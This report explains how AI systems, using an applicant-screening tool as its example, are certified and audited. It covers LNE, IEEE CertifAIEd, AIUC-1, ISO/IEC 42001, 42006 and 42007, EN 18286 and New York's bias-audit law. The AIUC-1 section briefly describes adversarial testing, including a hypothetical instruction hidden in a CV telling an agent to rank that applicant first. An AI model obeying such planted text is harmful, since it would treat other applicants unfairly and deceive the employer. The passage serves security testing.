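| 2 | Samples of the product | Samples from the market | Tests through an ordinary customer account |
| 3 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory and assessment of production | Tests of new releases before customers get them |
| 4 | Samples of the product | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and assessment of production | Tests of new releases and of the live service |
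| 5 | Samples of the product and, if surveillance includes management-system audits, an initial audit | As in type 4, with assessment of production, management-system audits or both | The same tests, with audits of the supplier |
| 6 | A service or process | Management-system audits and assessment of the service or process | Hosting and support, or the development process |

Surveillance of software should sample different versions, customers' settings and the applications the system receives, because these are where differences arise. Copies of one version are identical, so testing a second copy adds nothing. Factory-made bolts, by contrast, differ because tools wear and steel varies, so an inspector learns something from each new sample.

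Type 1a suits a version that the supplier freezes, such as a program that an employer installs on its own servers and never updates. Under this type, the certification body may let a manufacturer declare that later items match the certified sample. Such a declaration is reasonable for bolts from the same production line but not for a retrained model, which is a new design.

Market sampling works better for online software than for most goods. ISO/IEC warns that market sampling can require extensive resources and that it finds faults only after customers have the product. But an assessor of the screening service needs only a customer account, and could also use it to check whether the supplier had sent the laboratory a better version than its customers use. The supplier can replace a faulty version for every employer at once, although applicants whom that version rejected may already have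 lost their chance at a job.

The American National Standards Institute's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), which requests an international guide to AI schemes, singles out types 5 and 6. Type 5 is the better choice for the screening system as a product because it combines repeated tests with a review of how the supplier makes changes. Its value depends on how often the tests take place. If the supplier releases a version every three weeks, about 17 a year, and one is faulty, testing one randomly chosen release a year has a 6% chance of catching it. Testing four raises the chance to 24%. A fault that persists across releases is much easier to find.

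### A process scheme: LNE

The French national testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes suppliers use to develop AI. According to *AI Processes Certification* (Delaborde, 2023), certifying the product instead would show that the AI behaves as required, but testing costs, differences between industries and a lack of test methods make this difficult. LNE therefore wrote a voluntary process certification scheme for machine learning in any industry. A working group of large and small companies, consultants and industry clusters met seven times, and LNE held a public consultation and mock audits.

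The scheme covers four processes. In design, the supplier turns a customer's needs into specifications and agrees acceptance criteria. In development, it controls the quality of its data, including how representative they are and whether the training and test sets are independent. In evaluation, people separate from the developers have to test the model under real operating conditions. Maintenance covers communication with users and any learning after deployment. The supplier chooses its own technical solutions but has to document and justify them.

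LNE's auditors review the application and then visit the supplier. A committee decides whether to grant the certificate. LNE audits the supplier again after 12 and 24 months and renews the certificate after three years. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reports that the first certificate went to Axionable, a consultancy with 50 employees. Other clients include the road builder Colas and the data laboratory of the bank Crédit Agricole.

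According to LNE's *Certification of processes for AI*, the scheme does not set requirements for the AI functions themselves. For the screening system, an auditor would check that the supplier and its customers had agreed on a maximum rate of wrong rejections and that the supplier had measured the actual rate properly. The supplier could obtain the certificate even if the agreed maximum were 10%. Suppliers also prepare a product sheet with the system's intended use, limits and performance, where an employer can at least find the rate.

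### A product scheme: IEEE CertifAIEd

The engineers' association IEEE runs CertifAIEd, a scheme that certifies the ethics of individual AI products. The supplier and IEEE's experts agree on the scope of the assessment, then draw up an ethics profile that determines which criteria apply. The experts compare the supplier's evidence with these criteria, and a successful product receives a certificate, a mark and a place in a public registry. According to IEEE, the scheme covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and Vienna was the first city to earn the mark.

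IEEE certifies a product but describes the object of assessment as "ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is closer to LNE's approach than the word "product" suggests. An assessor of the screening system might ask who is accountable for a wrong rejection and how the supplier looked for bias. This differs from running 1,196 applications through the system and counting errors in four groups. The four phases that IEEE describes end with the award of the mark. An employer has reason to ask whether anyone checks the system afterwards, because in ISO/IEC's typology the right to use a mark depends on surveillance or on certification of a whole batch.

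In 2026 IEEE also offers a cheaper basic review by a trained assessor. The supplier pays $499 a year for a listing, and the assessor can use a logo with the words "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that this review does not meet the requirements for certification. A supplier can later upgrade for a one-time fee of $2,999, less the listing fee.

### A scheme for AI agents as a service: AIUC-1

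AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also sells insurance for them. The standard treats an agent partly as a product and partly as a continuing service. *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Fin, a supplier of customer-service agents, lists the standard's areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Certification usually takes four to ten weeks and is valid for 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months.

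The evidence is more technical than in the other two schemes. Sensiba, an auditing firm, reports that an auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. If the screening system were an agent, a tester could hide an instruction in a CV telling it to put that applicant first. If 3,000 independent attacks of one kind all failed, the success rate of such attacks would very probably be below 0.1%. This figure would not cover attacks nobody had thought of, or show how often the agent rejects a qualified nurse who submits an honest CV.

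The company updates AIUC-1 every quarter, so it can respond quickly to new attacks. However, two certificates from the same year may be based on different requirements, so a buyer needs to know which edition applied.

Suppliers that sell agents to other businesses were the first to adopt AIUC-1 certification. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that its agents for accounting firms were the first in their category to obtain the certificate, after an assessment by the auditor Schellman. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, includes AIUC-1 certificates in its registry of cloud providers.

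| | LNE | IEEE CertifAIEd | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Development process | AI product, mainly its ethics governance | AI agent and the supplier's controls |
| Requirements | Good practice from design to maintenance | Transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Six areas, including security and reliability |
| Main evidence | Documents and site audits | Supplier's evidence, judged by experts | Code, configuration, logs and adversarial tests |
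| Validity | Three years, with yearly audits | No term in IEEE's programme description | 12 months, with tests at least quarterly |
| Early holders | Axionable, Colas, Crédit Agricole | City of Vienna | Fieldguide |

An employer worried about attacks on the screening system would learn most from AIUC-1, and one that wants to know whether the supplier works carefully would learn most from LNE. Applicants care most about how often the system wrongly rejects people like them, and the employer would still need the test results to find that out.

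### ISO/IEC 42007, a guide for AI schemes

The three schemes describe what they certify so differently that a buyer can hardly compare them. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to give the owners of AI schemes a common framework. ANSI proposed it in June 2024, arguing that certification of management systems was well under way but that there was no international guidance on certifying AI systems as products. Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, who co-wrote *AI Certification*, leads the project. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), the international committee for AI standards, approved a joint working group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment.

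The recommendations described here come from the June 2024 working draft, and the final standard may differ. That draft had 38 pages, while the one that ISO/IEC published for comment in August 2026 has 24. Both are guidance, so a scheme can depart from them.

The ISO/IEC working draft recommends that every scheme have a procedure for identifying exactly which AI system is being assessed. The scheme owner can name the systems that qualify or let suppliers describe their own within set parameters. The draft compares the result to the "target of evaluation" in IT security, where a certificate applies only to a precisely described product.

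*Intended use.* The description should cover both the system's objectives and its intended purpose, because they may differ. For example, the screening system's objective might be to predict which applicants a recruiter would shortlist, while its purpose is to find suitable employees. If recruiters have overlooked good candidates in the past, the system can predict their choices accurately and still miss suitable employees. The description can also cover users' competence and any vulnerable users, such as children.

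The life cycle of an AI system runs from the first idea through development, deployment and operation to retirement. The draft distinguishes the stages a scheme covers from those an assessor examined in a particular case, and it calls for the certificate to name the stages examined. Otherwise, an employer could mistake an assessment of the development stage for one of the system in daily use.

The draft lists 25 properties, from accuracy to verifiability. Some commentators objected that assessing all of them would take too long, and the drafters replied that scheme owners would choose a few. The drafters also expected to drop any property that nobody could express as a requirement. A table in an annex was to give a description, controls, assessment methods and reference standards for each property, but in June 2024 every cell was still empty.

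For the certificate itself, the draft suggests:

- a unique number, the name of the scheme and its owner, and the requirements with their publication dates
- the identity of the AI system, its owner, and its intended purpose, users and uses
- the issuer, the date of issue, any expiry date and the deadline for the next assessment
- the bodies that carried out the assessment and whether they hold accreditation

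The list omits measured results and sample sizes. A certificate for the screening system could contain every suggested item without showing whether the laboratory had tested 300 applications or 30,000, or how close the system came to the limit. LNE's product sheet is better in this respect because it includes performance.

The guide also does not specify how to describe an AI system in detail, so ISO/IEC members have proposed a separate standard, NP 26741.

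Members began voting on a committee draft of the guide on 20 November 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD 42007*. The German public had until 3 November 2026 to comment on the next draft. A draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75% of voting member bodies, followed by a confirmation vote on a final draft (ISO, 2026). ANSI had aimed for publication by July 2027, but DAkkS now expects it in late 2027. Until the guide is published, scheme owners have no agreed international guide written for AI.

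### The dispute over joint certification

The 2024 working draft records four views on the "joint certification" of an AI system and the management system behind it. Supporters considered the combination the strongest basis for trust. Others wanted to certify only the AI system, because an organisation that sets its own objectives may set them too low.

A third group thought a new name was unnecessary and might confuse the market, because many product schemes already cover the manufacturer's management system. The drafters replied that they could drop the name, but that the idea went further than existing practice. Schemes of types 5 and 6 may simply accept the manufacturer's management-system certificate, whereas in joint certification the product assessor would examine the relevant controls much more closely.

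The remaining objection was that the guide gave too much prominence to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, particularly given the EU's AI Act and the European Commission's request for standards to support it. Scheme owners who work with other requirements would lose flexibility.

The drafters' case for closer examination is persuasive, provided that the product assessor does the extra work. Suppose the supplier's procedures require a bias test before each release. An auditor of the management system may be satisfied that the procedure exists and that staff follow it. In a joint assessment, the product assessor could repeat the test on the version under assessment and compare the figures with the supplier's record. This would also answer much of the objection that organisations may aim too low, because the scheme, not the supplier, would set the limit. Joint certification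 adds little if the assessor only files a copy of the management-system certificate.

The term "joint certification" is already used in two senses. LNE's *ISO 42001 certification* invites clients to "opt for joint certification", meaning a management-system certificate together with LNE's process certificate. In the ISO/IEC draft, the term includes certification of the AI system itself. An employer that knows the draft could therefore assume that LNE had certified a supplier's screening system, when it had certified only the supplier's organisation and methods.

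### How people read certificates and labels

Suppliers and certifiers often claim more for certificates than the schemes support. Delaborde states that LNE's scheme is "not meant to certify the AI product itself", yet LNE says on its ISO 42001 page that the same scheme reliably demonstrates the performance, robustness and ethics of AI solutions. LNE also quotes a manager at Colas who describes the company's product, Infracare, as certified. Fieldguide announced that its certificate "validates" that its agents operate safely, although a tester can only show that they withstood particular attacks and met particular requirements. Customers are unlikely to notice these distinctions when certificate holders blur them.

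In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) studied public reactions to labels by interviewing 12 people and surveying a census-representative sample of 302. Labels increased respondents' trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels can ease concerns about privacy and data protection but are less able to ease doubts about a model's performance. Because the survey used scenarios, it measured how people expect to behave rather than how they behave with real systems.

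Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found less support for labels in *In Seal We Trust?*, a preregistered online study. Seals generally did not affect participants' trust in an AI system, though trust rose among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. A new certifier may therefore gain little from a well-designed logo until people know and respect its work. Participants wanted verification most but understood seals for it least. People who want proof that someone has checked the system itself may struggle to tell such a seal from one that certifies the supplier's methods.

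## Certification of an organisation's management system

An employer that rents a system for screening job applications depends on the supplier to retrain the model, correct its faults and handle applicants' complaints long after any test of the software. A management-system certificate is an independent body's statement that the supplier organises this work as a standard requires.

For AI, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI, so both the supplier and the employer could seek a certificate.

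### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Other management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, use the same sequence of clauses.

| Clause | Main requirement | Example for the supplier of the screening system |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Context | Identify who and what affects the organisation's AI work, and set the boundaries of the management system | List employers, applicants and regulators as interested parties |
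| 5 Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | Name a manager who can stop a release |
| 6 Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess effects on people and society, set objectives | Examine what happens to applicants with career gaps |
| 7 Support | Provide competent staff, resources and documents | Train the staff who label past applications |
| 8 Operation | Carry out the plans and control changes | Test each new version for bias before release |
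| 9 Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit internally, report to top management | Track wrongful rejections and discuss them every quarter |
| 10 Improvement | Correct failures and remove their causes | Find out why a faulty version reached customers |

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks these clauses into 159 questions that an auditor can answer one at a time to assess conformity.

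Annex A adds a reference list of 38 controls on policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for outsiders, responsible use and relations with other companies. An organisation first decides which controls its risks call for, then checks Annex A for any it has overlooked. It records the result in a *statement of applicability*, where it must justify every control it includes or leaves out. An employer that only rents the screening system could justify leaving out controls on model development, but the supplier, which trains the model on past applications, could hardly leave out those on data quality.

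ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its objectives, its criteria for acceptable risk and its performance measures. One supplier might tolerate a gap of two percentage points between the rates at which equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist, and another a gap of ten. Both could obtain a certificate if they had reasons for their limits and followed their own procedures. This freedom lets a hospital and a film-streaming company use the same standard, but an employer cannot tell from the certificate alone which limit its supplier chose.

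### How a certification proceeds

The certification body has to follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, sets out clauses from both standards in a checklist for applicants, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

The supplier first proposes a scope, for example "development and operation of the screening service". It must also disclose whether consultants helped build its management system, and who they were. The certification body then checks that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The supplier therefore could not exclude the team that collects its training data, but it could exclude an unrelated product, such as a tool for analysing video interviews.

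Large companies often certify only part of their AI business. Amazon Web Services' first certificate, announced in November 2024, covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. In March 2025, Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Users of other AI products from either company could not rely on these certificates. Certification bodies must disclose a certificate's scope and status to anyone who asks.

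The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study documents such as the AI policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and report in writing on whether the supplier is ready for stage 2. Before the audit, the supplier must say whether any relevant information, such as source code or raw data, is too confidential to show. If the certification body decides that it cannot adequately audit the management system without this material, the audit must wait until the supplier grants access. Otherwise the audit can go ahead, so a supplier may obtain a certificate without any auditor having read its code.

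In stage 2, the auditors check whether the supplier follows its own policies and procedures. They interview staff, watch them work and read records, usually at the supplier's offices. An auditor might pick a complaint from a rejected applicant and trace it through the files to see who investigated it, what they found and whether anyone corrected the model.

The auditors can read only a sample of the records. Suppose the supplier made 200 changes to its models and skipped the required bias test for 10 of them. An auditor who draws 10 of the 200 records at random has a 59% chance of finding none of the skipped tests. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a warning about sampling in the audit report, but not on the certificate, which is usually all that an employer sees.

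When the auditors find that the supplier does not meet a requirement, they record a *nonconformity* and the evidence for it. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, while a minor one does not. For example, one missing signature on a test report would probably be minor, while a pattern of releases without any bias test would probably be major. The auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution. The supplier has to analyse the cause and propose a correction.

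People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The certification body must first verify that the supplier has corrected every major nonconformity. For minor ones, it only has to accept the supplier's plan for correcting them, so a newly certified supplier may still have known faults. If the body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2.

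The certificate normally runs for three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year except the year of recertification, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always cover internal audits, complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities. The body can continue the certificate on the audit leader's recommendation, without the independent decision required for initial certification, unless the leader reports a major nonconformity or another reason for possible suspension.

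Between visits, the supplier has to report matters that could affect its management system, such as a change of ownership or key staff. It may not have to report a new model if the procedures stay the same. The auditors may therefore see records for only a few of the versions released between two visits.

Before the three-year certification cycle ends, a recertification audit covers the whole management system and its record since the last certification decision. If the supplier refuses an audit or persistently fails to meet the requirements, the certification body must suspend the certificate. If the supplier does not resolve the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

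### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An experienced auditor of factories may know little about machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires each auditor to have:

- education or training equivalent to university level
- at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's experience related to AI systems
- at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems
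- at least ten days of auditing, or three complete audits of management systems, in the past five years

One year of AI experience is a modest requirement for someone who has to judge how a supplier tests a neural network. The audit team as a whole must therefore know the relevant technical field and how it is applied, such as language processing in recruitment. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Those who review the audit report need similar knowledge.

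Experienced AI auditors were scarce when ISO/IEC published the standard. An audit leader would normally have taken part in at least three audits against ISO/IEC 42001. For up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information-security management systems can count instead. Until the end of 2027, the person leading a supplier's audit may therefore have learned the work mainly in information security.

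ISO/IEC 42006 has an annex for calculating how long an audit should last. The certification body may divide the time among its auditors but may not reduce the total. The total must include report writing and team discussion, and the body must add time if it needs to evaluate corrections of nonconformities. These rules limit how far certification bodies can compete by offering cheaper, shorter audits.

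The rules on impartiality are also stricter than the general ones. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment". The general rules allow it to outsource some audit work, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not. The client still chooses and pays the certification body, so a body known for strict audits may lose customers to a more lenient one.

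ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to have insurance or other cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. The standard's introduction, as reproduced in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), allows a product certification scheme to use the management-system certificate to avoid duplicate work. However, the certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The supplier of the screening system may therefore advertise that its management system is certified, but not that the software is.

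### EN 18286 and the EU AI Act

Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC wrote EN 18286:2026 for this purpose. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, the standard is the first published in support of the Act and applies to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286:2026 |
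|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Manage AI responsibly and achieve the organisation's objectives | Meet the provider's duties under the AI Act |
| Intended organisations | Those that provide, develop or use AI, anywhere | Those that provide AI systems, especially high-risk ones, in the EU |
| Object | AI management system | Quality management system that covers the AI system's life cycle |
| Main source of goals | The organisation's own policy, objectives and risk criteria | The Act's legal requirements |
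| Freedom over content | The organisation can leave out Annex A controls if it justifies this | Article 17 sets a legal minimum |

Article 17 of the AI Act lists 13 elements that a quality management system must contain, including a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for design and testing, data management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and a division of responsibilities among managers and staff. A supplier could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without a procedure for reporting serious incidents to European authorities, which Article 17 requires. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the supplier assesses the effects on applicants and then sets its own criteria for how much risk to them it will accept, whereas the AI Act makes applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights the starting point.

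ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 still overlap substantially. A supplier that already trains staff, controls documents, audits itself and corrects failures under ISO/IEC 42001 can use the same routines for EN 18286. The employer that rents the screening system may find ISO/IEC 42001 useful, but EN 18286 is not aimed at organisations that only use AI.

CEN-CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

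Suppliers should read that decision closely before claiming a legal benefit from it, because the presumption of conformity applies only to requirements that the standard covers. In its request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which deal with matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17, on quality management systems, is not among them, although CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17". Whatever its effect on the quality management system, the citation gives a supplier no grounds to presume that its AI system ranks applicants accurately.

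### From a certified management system to a safe AI system

Buyers rarely care about a supplier's management system for its own sake. They hope that a well-run supplier makes safe products. For the screening system, the argument has five premises:

1. The auditors judged the management system correctly.
2. The supplier works in the same way when no auditor is present.
3. The screening system is within the scope of the certificate.
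4. The supplier's objectives and limits are strict enough to protect applicants.
5. The supplier's procedures can find and correct the faults that matter.

If all five hold, the certificate is good evidence that the screening system is safe. An employer can check the scope by reading the certificate. The audit rules give some reason to trust the auditors' judgement, but auditors examine only a sample and can miss problems. Annual visits make it harder for a supplier to abandon its procedures, but a supplier that knows the date can tidy its records beforehand. ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows unannounced audits, for instance to investigate a complaint, but does not make them routine.

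The supplier's limits are a weaker point, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets the supplier set them. The auditors must check that the supplier has identified the controls that its risk assessment shows are necessary. They can object if it has ignored applicants altogether, but they have no external figure to replace a lenient limit. Effective procedures also depend on technical methods that may not exist. A supplier can run its bias test before every release and keep perfect records, yet miss the same kind of fault each time because the test is not designed to detect it.

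A weaker form of the argument works without every premise. Suppose 70 of 100 suppliers sell a system that meets the employer's limit, and 60% of them hold a certificate, compared with 40% of the other 30. Then 42 certified suppliers sell a system that meets the limit and 12 sell one that does not. The chance that a supplier's system meets the limit is therefore 78% among certified suppliers, compared with 70% among all suppliers, whatever the reason for the difference in certification rates. If both groups were equally likely to hold certificates, the chance would be 70% with or without a certificate.

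Kuch and Kirmes go further and call the certified management system the "only trust anchor available" for deep neural networks. A good argument for giving certification weight is that a test can find only the faults it covers, whereas a supplier with a working complaints process may discover and correct a fault nobody had expected. This advantage matters more as models change faster and people use them in more ways.

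The main objection to certifying a management system is that the auditors do not have to test any AI system. They may read the supplier's test reports, but then they are relying on the supplier's own measurements. The certificate is therefore best used together with independent tests of the AI system. The tests show how the current version behaves, and the certificate gives some reason to expect the supplier to respond when a later version goes wrong.

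A narrow scope can weaken even a careful audit. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the supplier's risk assessment to include services only partly within the scope, such as shared computers and outsourced work. If the supplier of the screening system licensed a language model from another company, the auditors would ask how the supplier checks that model but would not normally audit the company that made it.

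### What conformity leaves out

Even if an organisation meets nearly all the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, its controls may be at an early stage of development. Surve and colleagues illustrate this with Meridian Robotics, a fictional operator of mobile robots. They wrote company documents with deliberate strengths and weaknesses and assessed them against their 159 questions. Meridian conformed on 143 of them, or 89.9%. On the other 16, they found eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement.

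The researchers then scored each practice from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, such as how consistently the company applied it. They rated a practice's assurance as high if its scores for monitoring, improvement and coordination between parts of the system averaged at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers, about 34%, reached that level. Four other methods of calculation gave shares from 22.4% to 46.2%.

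These percentages describe an invented company and depend on a scale that the researchers designed, so they do not show how common such gaps are among certified organisations. One analyst also derived all 159 questions, and other assessors might have scored the evidence differently. Meridian would have had to correct its seven major nonconformities before receiving a certificate. The case does show how a company can meet a requirement with a practice it hardly monitors. For the screening system, a procedure for reviewing complaints might satisfy an auditor even if nobody used the complaints to improve the model.

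Some of the weaknesses in the Meridian documents are plausible in a real company. Meridian did not monitor how well its models performed in use, and it recorded controls as implemented without evidence that anyone operated them. It also excluded the robots' communication network from the scope, although that network carried the stop commands. A supplier of screening software could make a similar mistake by leaving out the connection through which employers set the cut-off score.

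Another difficulty is that ISO/IEC 42001 follows the structure of an organisation, while faults arise in particular parts of a machine. The researchers classed 127 of Meridian's 159 answers under governance and only 32 under technical parts or human supervision. They also applied their method to an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Two of the findings were major nonconformities of equal severity. One concerned the company's communication about the accident, and the other concerned the control logic that made the car pull over after the collision. An auditor's count of major nonconformities would not distinguish between them, although the first requires better rules on disclosure and the second requires engineers to change and test the software.

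The researchers could answer only 51 of the questions about Cruise from public records, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities. This is weak evidence about Cruise's management as a whole, because accident investigators write mostly about failures.

### Evidence from older management standards

Companies have used ISO 9001 (quality), ISO 14001 (environmental management) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security) for much longer than ISO/IEC 42001. The older standards also leave companies to set many of their own objectives. Researchers who study the effects of these standards have to account for selection, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate.

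*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as more capable managers. The results suggest that a quality standard does more for business performance than for safety, which is not its main purpose.

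Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities with an ISO 14001 certificate spent less time in violation of the law, even after the study modelled the decision to seek certification. Such a model relies on assumptions about why facilities seek certification, so the result is weaker than one from an experiment that assigns certificates at random.

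OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing health and safety at work, provides a closer comparison because it was aimed directly at safety. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) estimates that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by about 20%. This is a substantial effect for a standard that set requirements for management rather than a maximum number of injuries.

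Companies differ widely in how seriously they take a standard, and averages hide this. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, found that certified organisations in Canada often followed the standard ceremonially, to look well managed to outsiders. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation From Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that, after certification, facilities that implemented ISO 14001 poorly had worse environmental performance than those that implemented it well. Both groups held the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to tell them apart.

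ISO/IEC 27001 is in some ways the standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001, since it also covers software companies and uses a statement of applicability. But studies of it have focused on share prices and profits, and a rise in either does not show that certified companies suffer fewer security breaches.

These findings give buyers some reason to expect that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates will, on average, go to better-run companies and lead some of them to improve, but they don't show how large these effects will be. Employers count injuries in roughly comparable ways and regulators record violations of air-quality law, so researchers could check whether certified companies did better. When an AI system that screens job applicants wrongly rejects someone, the error usually goes unrecorded because neither the employer nor the applicant knows the decision was wrong. Without such records, it is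 harder to measure the benefits of certification or to detect companies that adopt the standard only symbolically.

An employer can reduce this problem by asking for the supplier's statement of applicability, risk criteria and records of past faults as well as its certificate. The statement of applicability shows which controls the supplier left out and why, and the risk criteria show what harm it considers acceptable. The fault records are even more useful because they can give some evidence that the management system works in practice, for example by showing how the supplier discovered a biased version, how long the correction took and which applicants it reassessed.

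## Audits of AI systems in use

A supplier's fault records contain only faults that someone noticed. An employer or regulator can ask an outsider to examine a system that screens job applications while it is in use, to learn how it treats applicants. People usually call this an "audit", but auditors of management systems, data scientists and accountants mean different things by the word.

### Three meanings of "audit"

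A management system auditor checks how an organisation works against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 and against the organisation's own policies.

Data scientists use "audit" to mean measuring what a deployed system does. For example, they might compare the share of male job applicants shortlisted last year with the share of female applicants shortlisted. The measure may come from a law, the client or the auditor. Unless one of them also sets a limit, the auditor can report the figure but cannot say that the system passed.

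Accountants use ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements, to examine statements other than financial accounts. The criteria for judging a statement may come from a law, an industry body or the company itself, but readers must be able to see them. The accountant must first judge whether the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A limit on the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates could meet these requirements, whereas "the system is fair" would not.

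ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state, for example, that the supplier's figure for the gap is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest that the figure is wrong. An accountant who cannot obtain enough evidence may qualify the conclusion or decline to give one.

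| Kind of audit | Who sets the criteria | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Management-system audit | A standards body and the organisation itself | The management system conforms, or fails to on listed points |
| Measurement of outputs | A law, the client or the auditor | A figure, plus a pass or fail if someone has set a limit |
| Assurance under ISAE 3000 | A law, an industry body or the company, if the accountant finds the criteria suitable | A positive opinion (reasonable assurance) or "nothing came to light" (limited assurance) |

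### What New York's Local Law 144 requires

New York City was the first place to require output audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which took practical effect in July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their websites and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, although employers do not have to offer one.

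The first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but does not have to look at age or disability. The data normally come from real use of the tool, and several employers that rent the same tool may pool their data. If the real data are insufficient for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain how they were produced.

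### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The impact ratio then compares this rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the screening system shortlists 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, so American enforcement agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact.

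The ratio does not account for qualifications. If 30% of the men and 20% of the women were qualified, a system that picked exactly the qualified applicants would also have a ratio of 0.67. A lottery would have a ratio of about 1. An impact ratio can therefore show that a system needs a closer look, but it cannot show whether a gap comes from bias in the system or from a difference in qualifications between the groups.

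For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 15 are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.33, which the required calculation would not show.

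Small groups make the figures unstable. In a hypothetical example that the city published with its rules, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33, and only three of the 12 scored above the median. If one more had, the ratio would be 0.44. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but with the example's 168 applicants, even a group of four is above that threshold and must be included.

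### An audit without a pass mark

The employer with a ratio of 0.67 may keep using the screening system if it publishes the figure. Local Law 144 has no minimum ratio and does not require the employer to correct anything.

A conformity assessment needs specified requirements, and the bias audit has none for the tool. The auditor carries out the determination step, here a measurement, but nobody then decides whether the result is good enough, so the audit is not a conformity assessment of the tool. The law does set requirements for the employer, such as a recent audit, a published summary and timely notice. A city official who checks these is assessing the employer's conformity, and an employer could pass even if its tool selects women at a tenth of the rate of men.

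An employer could turn the same measurement into a conformity assessment by writing a minimum ratio of 0.8 into its contract with the supplier. Some auditors have added their own verdicts. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes one who declared that tools had "passed" various standards, even where most applicants' sex or race was unknown. The study found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. It recommends that auditors reach a verdict under published guidelines, as financial auditors do.

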